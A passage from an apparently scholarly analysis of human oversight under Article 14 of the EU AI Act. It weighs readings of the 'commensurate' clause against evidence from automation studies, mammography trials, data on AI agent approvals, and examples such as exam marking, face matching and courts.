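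The exception would also have been narrow, since it applied only to intervening in the system's operation or stopping it. Even under Parliament's version, overseers would have needed to understand the system, monitor it and be able to disregard its output. The exception's removal therefore doesn't show that the legislators wanted more human approvals for autonomous systems, or that they rejected every reduction in direct supervision.

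The power to intervene can be worth keeping even if people often use it badly. Suppose software controls a patient's anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist can take over. Of 100 takeovers, 30 correct a mistake and 70 replace a good dose with a worse one. If each correction does as much good as each bad change does harm, patients as a group would have been better off without the takeovers. But the 30 patients whose dose was wrong needed somebody who could take over. Before it considers removing the control, the provider should help the anaesthetist recognise those cases, for instance by showing how the patient responded to the last change.

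A stop function also needs more thought in anaesthetic software than on a conveyor belt. Halting the software in a safe state could mean holding the last dose for a minute, sounding an alarm and handing control to the anaesthetist. The argument from medical devices is therefore strongest against crude forms of intervention, such as a button that just cuts the power.

### From approving outputs to setting limits

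Under the change-of-kind reading, people have a different job when a system is too fast or complex for them to check every output. Baum and Laux offer the best support for this reading, though they were not interpreting the commensurate clause. A person who sets limits in advance asks whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, whereas a reviewer asks whether a given decision was acceptable.

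The control room could forbid the ambulance software to give a low rank to any call that mentions chest pain, or to leave a district with fewer than two ambulances. A supervisor could watch waiting times across the city, with the power to return all calls to the dispatchers. Each month, a doctor could review the cases in which a patient died or nearly died and tighten the limits if necessary.

Baum and Laux describe a similar division of work as layered oversight. Some people monitor individual decisions as they happen, others look for patterns across many decisions, and others check that the organisation follows its legal duties. This helps with autonomous systems because some faults show up only across many decisions. A dispatcher who approves one ambulance at a time won't notice that one neighbourhood waits four minutes longer than the rest, but a supervisor who compares waiting times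 across the city might see it quickly.

Baum and Laux argue convincingly that good on-the-loop oversight can protect people better than a formal approval step, but they compare a well-prepared overseer with someone who approves decisions without checking them. They do not show that such an overseer does better than a careful person with enough time to review each decision before approving it. For a small number of irreversible decisions, careful approval may still be the best protection.

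Monitoring an automated system is also harder than it sounds. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of the "ironies of automation", which argues that automation often leaves people with more demanding work and less practice at it. A dispatcher who has assigned ambulances every day for ten years knows which bridge floods and which hospital is always full. A successor who has only watched the software do it may not have learned these things, yet may have to take over 80 ambulances if it fails. If the provider replaces approvals with monitoring, it should therefore expect to spend more on training and practice.

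Much of Article 14 fits the change-of-kind reading, since it allows built-in measures and requires that people be able to monitor the system. Paragraph 4(d) is harder to fit, because it gives people the power to set aside a particular output. When the doctor reviews a death, it is too late to send the ambulance elsewhere, so someone in the control room must still be able to redirect a single ambulance while it is on the road, even if they rarely do.

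Another problem is that the word "commensurate" concerns amounts. A provider could remove two human checks, add one vague limit and say it had changed the kind of oversight, but an authority would still have to ask whether the new measures are enough. In the earlier example, the staff stopped eight of the ten dangerous mistakes. If the limits stop five and the supervisor stops one, four mistakes get through instead of two, and twice as many patients wait too long. The new arrangement may still be acceptable, perhaps because ambulances now reach everyone else faster, but the provider has to show that.

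### The circle in "level of autonomy"

Under recital 12's explanation of autonomy, each human approval step the provider adds lowers the level of autonomy that the oversight is supposed to match. The level of autonomy therefore depends partly on the oversight, although so far it has looked like a fact about the system that the provider fits the oversight to.

Griesel and Matschak's article shows how easily this happens. They describe the expert group's models (in the loop, on the loop and in command) as a way to classify systems by their degree of automation. Under that approach, a provider would have to choose oversight that fits the system's level of autonomy, but could determine that level only from the oversight it had chosen.

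A toy calculation makes the consequences clearer. Suppose autonomy and oversight each run from 0 to 10, and every point of human approval removes a point of autonomy:

autonomy = 10 − oversight

A simple version of the reading that greater autonomy calls for more oversight would require at least as much oversight as autonomy. Every provider would then need at least five points of oversight, whether its software dispatched ambulances or marked essays. This result is consistent but strange, because the level of autonomy would no longer distinguish one system from another.

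A simple version of the trade-off reading does worse. Suppose the oversight required is 10 minus the level of autonomy, so that more autonomy permits less oversight. Substituting the equation above gives:

required oversight = 10 − (10 − oversight) = oversight

If greater autonomy permits less oversight, then whatever amount of oversight the provider chooses is the amount required. If the provider removes the dispatchers who oversee the software, the software becomes more autonomous, and that greater autonomy justifies having removed them. Nobody can really measure autonomy or oversight numerically, but the problem does not depend on exact measurements. A provider must not be able to justify weaker oversight by citing the autonomy that the weaker oversight created.

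Assessing autonomy before adding any oversight avoids the circle, as long as the assessment relies on features that an approval button wouldn't change. Griesel and Matschak list several criteria from the draft of ISO/IEC 22989. One is whether someone outside the system monitors it, which brings back the circle because monitoring is a form of oversight. Others describe the system itself, such as how well it adapts to changes, whether it can assess its own performance, and whether it plans ahead. Ambulance software that applies a fixed list of symptoms scores low on these. Software that learns from last month's calls and moves ambulances to where it predicts the next accident scores high, even if a dispatcher confirms every move.

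A provider that measures autonomy in this way may find that no available oversight is good enough. Suppose the software reassigns 80 ambulances every ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to follow, and the provider can't think of limits that would prevent the worst mistakes. The provider would then have to change the software, for example by allowing reassignments only every five minutes or only for planned hospital transfers. The clause would therefore limit how autonomous the system may be, as well as determine the oversight it needs.

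Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. If they can't do so at one level of autonomy, the provider has to choose a lower one. This restricts autonomy even though paragraph 3 regulates only oversight measures, the Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy, and the Act does not ban high-risk systems for being too autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues also want to restrict autonomy at the design stage, but they would rule out fully autonomous agents altogether, whereas Article 14 supports only a limit that depends on the system and on the oversight available for it.

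The provider may also have to repeat the assessment. Griesel and Matschak point out that a system can evolve during use to a higher or lower level of automation, so its original oversight may no longer be proportionate. An example would be software that started by ranking calls and then learned to predict them.

### Three things that can rise or fall separately

Much of the disagreement comes from using "more oversight" for three different things:

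- the frequency of human action, or how often a person has to do something for the system to keep working or to correct it;
- the power to intervene, or what people can change, how quickly, and for how many decisions at once;
- institutional checking, or how thoroughly people outside the daily operation test the system, investigate its mistakes and limit its use.

The expert group's remark about intervention in every decision concerns how often people intervene, and its remark about testing and governance concerns institutional checks. Part of Parliament's exception concerned the power to stop a system. Griesel and Matschak do not specify which of these three would have to increase with automation. They regret that the legislators set no rules on how often people must be involved in particular sectors, which leaves frequency largely open under the Act.

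A driverless shuttle service shows how frequency can fall while the other two rise. Article 14 would not apply to it directly, because under the amended Article 2(2) only a few of the Act's provisions cover high-risk AI in products such as vehicles. Most of the rules come from sector law, though the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. The example is still useful because the change in the human role is easy to see.

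Suppose a town has ten self-driving shuttles, each with a human driver on board. After a year, it removes the drivers and opens a control room.

| | Driver on board | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions per 100 km | 40 | 0.2 |
| What one person can stop | One shuttle, in about a second | One shuttle or all ten, in about three seconds |
| Who can lower speeds or close a junction to the shuttles | The manufacturer, in the next update | The control room, immediately |
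| Who investigates | The operator, after a crash | Independent engineers, after every emergency stop |
| Who tests software updates | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and independent engineers |

People now act 200 times less often, but each action can do more. If a shuttle misread a new road sign, a driver on board could correct only that vehicle, and the drivers of the other nine would each have to notice the same mistake. The control room can keep all ten away from the sign within minutes. The independent engineers also add a check that the town did not have before. Counting only human actions would therefore greatly understate the oversight that remains.

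In some respects, though, the control room is less able to intervene than a driver on board. At 30 km/h, a shuttle travels about 25 metres in three seconds, so the control room can't save a child who runs into the road, although a driver on board sometimes could. The shuttle has to brake by itself, which is defensible only if its automatic braking is at least as good as the driver's. The control room also depends on a working connection. If the connection fails, each shuttle must stop somewhere safe, and not on a level crossing.

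Mitchell and colleagues would be right that the service has new risks. One faulty update can affect ten vehicles at once, and someone who breaks into the control room's network might be able to steer or stop them all. The town needs stronger institutional checking partly because these risks did not exist when each vehicle had its own driver.

The town will also find it hard to prove that the new arrangement is safe enough. Suppose the shuttles caused four injuries per million kilometres with drivers on board, and the whole fleet covers 500,000 kilometres a year. A common rule of thumb is that if nobody is injured over a given distance, the injury rate is at most three divided by that distance, with 95% confidence. The fleet would have to drive for a year and a half, or 750,000 kilometres, without an injury before the town could say with that confidence that the shuttles were safer than before.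 Even if the true rate had fallen to three per million, the fleet would have only about a one in ten chance of driving that far without an injury.

For this reason, the town shouldn't wait for injuries to find out whether it was right to remove the drivers. Hard braking and near misses are much more common, so the engineers could compare them within weeks, if they first check that these events predict injuries. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's advisers likewise recommend incident reporting and learning from near misses. In the meantime, the town could remove the drivers from two shuttles and keep them on the other eight, so that it still has trained drivers to put back on board if hard braking or near misses become more common.

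## What does the evidence show about people overseeing automated systems?

Of the three readings of autonomy, the evidence best supports the one in which autonomy changes the kind of oversight needed. Reviewing every output of a good system can make its results worse, but people who only stand by tend to cope badly when it fails. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists gave a second reading only to the mammograms that software rated as riskiest, and found more cancers than with two readings of every mammogram. However, none of these researchers set out to interpret the commensurate clause, and most measured accuracy, which is only part of what Article 14 protects.

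### When the automation fails

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in a task such as process control or air traffic control. To rank these degrees, they used the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had separated, from collecting information to carrying out an action. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or also took on a later one.

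Few of the experimenters reported the size of the effects they found, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the results within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown, when people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
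| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results when the automation worked normally and worse results when it failed. The workload finding is the weakest, because workload fell with automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

The sharpest change came when software went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep better track of what is going on. But judging by the individual results they list, only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

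If the boundary is real, it lies earlier than many providers would expect. A hospital monitor that shows a patient's blood pressure falling is on the safer side, but software that recommends a particular drug has crossed it, even if a doctor must approve every dose. The doctor is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but she no longer works out the treatment herself and may be out of practice when the software stops working. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that an approval step keeps people ready to take over.

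These results support part of the more-oversight reading, since greater autonomy seems to create a risk that somebody has to manage. They also show why adding people to watch a screen may not be enough, because those people are least prepared to take over where the system does the most. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a sudden takeover is a serious concern. None of the 18 experiments exposed people to failures during training, so they don't show how much practice would help.

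Another reason for caution is that the participants were students in all but four of the experiments. The takeover results also concern complete breakdowns, which people notice, whereas an overseer under Article 14 often has to spot a wrong output from a system that seems to be running normally. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

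More recent work on cars hasn't settled the matter. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some researchers found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some also found a problem with workload, while others found that it was about the same as in manual driving.

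### When adding a person lowers performance

Other studies test whether adding a person improves on a working AI system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

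On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

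This is fairly strong evidence against requiring human approval for every output just because a system is powerful, and to that extent it supports the trade-off reading. But the experiments compared accurate and inaccurate systems, and accuracy is separate from autonomy. A hiring tool can be set up to reject applicants by itself or to wait for a signature, however accurate it is. The value of an approval step seems to depend on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

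Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so it can hide the most harmful ones. Suppose that in 100 cases a reviewer corrects six of the AI's errors but turns ten of its right answers into wrong ones. The AI alone would get four more cases right. But if each error she corrects would have done twice as much harm as each one she introduces, she prevents more harm than she causes (12 units against 10). Vaccaro and colleagues accept this point, and say that it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology or bail decisions if they reduce rare but very harmful errors.

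Accuracy is also not the only consideration in deciding who should make a decision. A defendant who wants a judge to hear him before she refuses bail has a claim to that hearing even if software predicts reoffending more accurately than she does.

The results varied widely between experiments, and about 85% of them came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. The AI systems also date from before mid-2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so the unfavourable case, where the AI is better alone, is probably more common now.

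### Can overseers learn to do better?

The most important challenge to this pessimism came in September 2026. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had any chance to learn. Most did not. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

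When people got feedback, people and AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 worse when people got no feedback. The difference is uncertain, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with the combination 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it. People without feedback may have found the explanations convincing and never learned which ones to doubt.

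None of the original experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so it may not have caused the improvement. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments to test whether it did. Still, the finding gives some support to the policy brief that proposed feedback for decision-makers, and it suggests that a provider should not judge a reviewer's usefulness by their early performance.

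Feedback is hard to arrange for many of the uses Annex III covers. A recruiter who agrees with a rejection never finds out how the applicant would have done in the job. An employer could interview a small random sample of rejected applicants and tell the recruiter how they did. This would be slow, but it would give her some feedback to learn from.

Another way to improve people's contribution is to give them only the part of the task that they do better than AI. Hardly anyone has tested this. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Sterz and colleagues describe a related design in which software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person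 picks one. For certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from that set.

People can also oversee a system better if they form a view independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes that cancelled out. A doctor who has already seen the AI's diagnosis is more likely to repeat its mistake. A provider might therefore get more protection from a doctor who diagnoses one patient in ten without seeing the AI's answer than from one who approves the AI's diagnoses for all ten, though these studies did not compare the two arrangements.

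### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides the best evidence on matching the amount of human review to risk. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

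In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For medium and high scores, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines both sets of results.

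| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval-cancer result is more modest than the table suggests. The rate was 12% lower, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a rate up to 20% higher as "not worse", so the trial met that standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

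Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply that only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups probably started with similar numbers of tumours. The next screening would presumably have found many of the extra cancers, and a few might never have caused harm. It is encouraging that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the AI group had no more of the mildest, low-grade kind than the other group.

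The trial cannot show that one radiologist is as good as two. It changed both the number of readers and the information each reader had, so the software's marks and scores may account for much of the improvement. Learning may also have contributed. The increase in detection was 20% after the first 80,000 women, lower than in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have got used to reading with AI as they saw what happened to the women they recalled. Chance could also explain the difference between the two results.

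The radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged 655 mammograms as extremely high-risk, and they had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%, or about 255. If they had recalled the other 400, total recalls would have risen by over a third. A few of those 400 may have had cancer, but the dismissals clearly spared many healthy women a frightening follow-up. When the software failed on 342 examinations, the trial sensibly fell back on the usual reading by two radiologists.

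For Article 14, the trial mostly supports matching oversight to risk, as in the invented benefits office. It provides less evidence about autonomy, because the software never cleared a woman by itself and a radiologist always had the final say. The software decided alone only how many radiologists would read each mammogram. That decision needs its own oversight, since a mammogram with a wrongly low score is read by one radiologist instead of two.

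A software update can change how many people read a scan, even if the rules stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one and found that the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, about half as many of these cancers would then have only one reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

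### Could the number of readers fall to zero?

The Swedish approach saves less time than a 44% cut in readings suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, puts a reading at 30 to 60 seconds. At that rate, the 48,444 readings that the Swedish radiologists avoided would have taken roughly 400 to 800 hours across four sites and 20 months. The Norwegian researchers concluded that halving the readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because radiologists spend much of their day on other work.

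They also thought that hospitals could currently replace only one of the two radiologists with AI, given European screening guidelines and their understanding of the AI Act. But they noted that "overseen" still needs a definition, and that definition might one day let AI read low-risk mammograms alone.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed studies of software that sorts chest X-rays with no human reader. On average, the software could handle 42.3% of them, and its sensitivity was 97.8%, compared with 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. This is the most attractive case for the trade-off reading, but such software would still miss about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. A patient told that everything is normal has no reason to ask for a second look.

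Someone also has to choose the AI score below which no radiologist reads the mammogram. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* that it is unclear how to choose this threshold, and they used 114,229 past mammograms to develop a method. A method like theirs could help a provider justify its threshold, but Article 14 would still require human oversight, however well the system performs on average.

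### What experienced users of AI agents do

Little evidence from trials exists for AI agents, but there are data on how people behave when using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch this off.

New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News puts the rates at about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Many of these users moved from approving the agent's actions to interrupting it when they saw a reason to, or in Baum and Laux's terms, from being gates to being switches.

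That fits the reading that the kind of oversight changes, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she has switched approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting. She may therefore intervene less in total even though she interrupts more.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The approval data cover only Anthropic customers who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Anthropic adds that some of the change may reflect users setting up the product the way they like it. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented any harm.

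Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that automatic checks would take over most approvals for users on several subscription plans, partly because users had been approving 97% of requests. Those users may well have been rubber-stamping, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. If five of 1,000 requests were dangerous and users refused 30, they may have refused all five or none of them.

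According to Anthropic, the automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. This is one of the few direct comparisons between two ways of overseeing an agent, and it suggests that routine approvals add little. But Anthropic tested its own product, chose the measures, and has a commercial interest in the result. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the mode submit about 25% more code changes.

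The findings also transfer poorly to high-risk uses. A programmer who watches Claude Code is protecting her own project and will usually suffer if it deletes the wrong files. When an agent screens job applicants, its mistakes harm the applicants, who can't see it working or stop it. An experienced recruiter might also switch approvals off, and an authority couldn't tell from her growing trust whether the applicants were safe.

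### Testing oversight where nobody knows the right answer

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify the true outcome without bias, which makes it hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on the system. Radiologists can check their decisions against a biopsy, but most overseers under the Act have no comparable test. If a recruiter accepts a low score for an applicant with an unusual career, for example, it can be hard to tell whether she was careless or agreed with the score after proper thought.

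It is therefore risky to apply a result from medicine to hiring or welfare. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, argue for testing oversight in the setting where people will do it. Testers could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when needed and correct the decisions that need correcting. They could also compare several designs. Langer and colleagues warn that such tests are expensive, that the results may not carry over to another setting, and that a software update may require a new test.

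When the right answers aren't known, a provider can test oversight by planting errors and counting how many people catch. The provider of a hiring tool could put 40 applications with misread qualifications among 2,000 ordinary ones and give them to two groups of recruiters. Suppose recruiters who must approve each rejection find 12 of the 40, and recruiters who check only the cases flagged as uncertain find 28. The provider would then have good reason to choose the second arrangement, at least for that kind of mistake. The test wouldn't show how well either group catches mistakes the provider hadn't thought to plant, such as bias against applicants from a particular district.

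A planted-error test also does not measure what a rejected applicant may care about most, which is whether someone considered her application individually and whether she can dispute the result. The provider can check part of this separately by submitting complaints from test applicants and recording how many get an explanation they could dispute, how long it takes, and whether the recruiter who answers has the authority to change the decision.

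## How does the context of use count, and who must respond when it changes?

The same software can need very different oversight in different settings, because the setting determines whether anyone has the time, knowledge and power to correct its mistakes. The provider has to plan for the setting before sale, but usually only the deployer sees the actual conditions. When these differ from what the provider planned for, the deployer must monitor the system and report problems, but the Act does not clearly require the deployer to reassess how much oversight is enough.

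### One marking tool in two settings

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) includes a system's intended purpose, technical properties and operating environment in its context. Five features of that environment matter most for human oversight: whether people can undo a mistake, how much time they have, how many cases they face, what they know, and how easily affected people can defend themselves.

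Software that marks essays is high-risk under Annex III. A teacher might use it for weekly homework, and an exam board might use it for a national university entrance exam.

| | Weekly homework | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a wrong mark | The teacher can change it at any time | Possible only until universities fill their places |
| Time for checking | A week | Ten days |
| Volume | 28 essays a week | 60,000 essays |
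| Who checks | A teacher who knows each pupil's writing | 40 seasonal examiners who see only candidate numbers |
| Position of the person marked | The pupil can ask the teacher | The candidate sees a total and has to file an appeal |

Suppose the software gets 2% of marks badly wrong in both settings. The teacher faces about one bad mark every two weeks. She would probably need to reread only the essays whose marks surprise her or the pupil, plus a few others.

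The exam board faces 1,200 wrong marks, and its examiners can't read every essay. At ten minutes an essay and seven hours a day, they can read 16,800 in ten days. The board could have them read the 9,000 essays closest to the entry threshold, where a wrong mark is most likely to deprive someone of a place. They could also read 3,000 chosen at random, to see whether the software makes serious mistakes elsewhere. That leaves time for 4,800 appeals.

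*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present, so the board doesn't need an examiner for every essay. But overriding a mark achieves little once the universities are full, and the board therefore has to do most of its checking before it releases the results.

Looking for patterns is more useful when the volume of decisions is high. The In Principle analysis describes software that decides on pay rises, where the overseers check only that the results stay within a set level of parity. The exam board could similarly compare average marks between regions and might find that the software penalises a dialect, but this comparison would not show that one candidate's second page had failed to scan. High volume is therefore a good reason to add statistical checks but a weak reason to drop individual ones.

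The teacher will notice when her best writer suddenly gets a low mark, though she may also have favourites. The examiners don't know the students, so they can't favour any of them, but they also can't tell when a mark is out of character. The provider could help the examiners by highlighting the passages that lowered the score, which the teacher may not need.

The candidates' position matters because the board may be tempted to rely on appeals to catch mistakes. A candidate who sees only a total doesn't know whether the software misjudged her, and most appeals may come from candidates with confident parents. Overseers have to find more of the mistakes when it is harder for the people affected to discover them.

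### Two people for a face match

The AI Act itself sets part of the oversight for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The provider's oversight measures must ensure this. The provider could build in two logins and hide the first person's answer from the second.

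The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who copies the first catches fewer errors. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, one reviewer would confirm 100, and two who judged independently would both confirm 10. If the second reviewer copied the first one's answer half the time, both would confirm 55. Even with separate screens, the real figure would probably be higher than 10, because a close resemblance can mislead both people.

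The second check also means that more true matches are missed. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of true matches, a single reviewer misses 50 out of 1,000, while a pair who must both confirm a match misses about 98. Police looking for a kidnapper may care more about these missed matches than about the extra work. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

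A stadium operator looking for banned fans always needs two people to confirm a match, if data protection law allows the system at all. Oddly, the police may need only one, although a false match could lead to an arrest. Since the harm is no less severe, the exception for the police must rest on something else, such as urgency, workload or the danger of missing a true match.

In the European Commission's text, the two-person check applies "in addition" to the measures the commensurate clause requires. It is therefore a minimum, and a provider can't avoid it by offering more accurate software. The legislators evidently thought that the provider should not decide the number of reviewers in this context.

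When the legislators let burdens reduce oversight in this exception, they named four fields and required the judgement to be made in EU or national law. The exception would hardly be necessary if every provider could already reduce oversight under paragraph 3 because it was burdensome. This supports the view that the provider's costs do not count under the commensurate clause.

The exception removes only the requirement for two people, so oversight must still be commensurate with the risks. An authority could insist that one person review each match carefully. Other provisions of the Act also forbid police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match. Those provisions cover law enforcement, so asylum cases depend more on the requirement that oversight be commensurate with the risks.

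### What can a court ask of a judge?

Being an expert in a decision does not make someone able to oversee the software that supports it. Courts are one example, since Annex III includes software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making* explains that organisations typically oversee decision-support software by having a professional interpret, review and, if necessary, challenge its output.

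Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop*, examined the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases of judges who review each output themselves, and concludes that overseeing the software is too big a task for these judges alone. Banks reaches this conclusion even though judges seem ideal for the task, since they have to weigh evidence, give reasons and sometimes disagree with experts. The paper proposes a different way of involving judges.

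One judge may not be enough to oversee the software. Suppose it overstates the risk that defendants with no fixed address will miss their trial. A judge who sees three such defendants a month can reject a score she finds unconvincing, but three cases won't reveal a pattern. A court office that collects the results of 20 such judges has 720 cases a year and could find the pattern.

Another problem, which Banks's article discusses, is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. A judge who distrusts homeless defendants might accept their high scores and question their low ones. She would make the software's error worse even though she was exercising her own judgement every time.

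Judicial independence also rules out some measures that would work elsewhere. An employer can make a recruiter explain each override, retrain her or give her other work. A court president who did the same to a judge could be putting pressure on her rulings. Even a chart of how often each judge departs from the score might create that pressure. A provider therefore can't simply copy a recruitment office's oversight plan for a court, even though judges are probably better trained than recruiters.

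*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) also argues against leaving the responsibility to individual judges, because they may lack full control over the systems. It proposes dedicated bodies that combine human design with human review. Such a body is sensible for faults that show up only across many cases, but it would need limits. If a justice ministry could change a risk threshold a week before a politically sensitive trial, it could influence the ruling. The body should test and correct the software and leave individual cases to judges.

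### Planning for a setting before seeing it

Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider's instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, including technical features that help the deployer interpret the output. The instructions must also state the intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that could create risks. The deployer learns mainly from these instructions what setting the provider intended.

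Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may choose how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

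Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. This applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how long and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and how they will carry out the oversight measures. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment.

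This assessment is the closest the Act comes to making deployers fit oversight to their own setting, but it has two large gaps. A supermarket chain that uses a hiring tool, for example, usually has no duty to make one. A deployer that does make one only has to describe its oversight in line with the provider's instructions, and does not have to show that the provider asked for enough oversight.

Griesel and Matschak note that the deployer depends on the provider's preparatory work. The provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge it can expect the deployer to have and to the presumable context of use. They think this duty is easy to meet, because a reasonable assessment seems to be enough and the provider doesn't have to investigate. The European Parliament wanted to require deployers to implement oversight in accordance with Article 14, to the extent that they control the system,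 but negotiators dropped this requirement. Griesel and Matschak add that it is still unclear how many qualified people a deployer needs.

Suppose the marking tool's provider instructs schools to have a qualified teacher review every mark, expecting about 30 essays a week. A school gives one teacher 300. She is competent and follows the instructions, but she has two minutes per essay. The oversight is too weak for this setting, even though the provider can say that it identified a reasonable measure and the school can say that it followed it. An authority could argue that the school did not give her the necessary support, or that the provider should have foreseen such workloads. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Act's wording doesn't guarantee that either would succeed.

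A provider can avoid much of this problem by stating its assumptions as conditions. It could state in the instructions that one teacher may review up to 60 essays a week, and that a school with more essays must add reviewers or hold back the remaining marks. It could also build the limit into the software. The school would then know when the original plan no longer fits and what to do.

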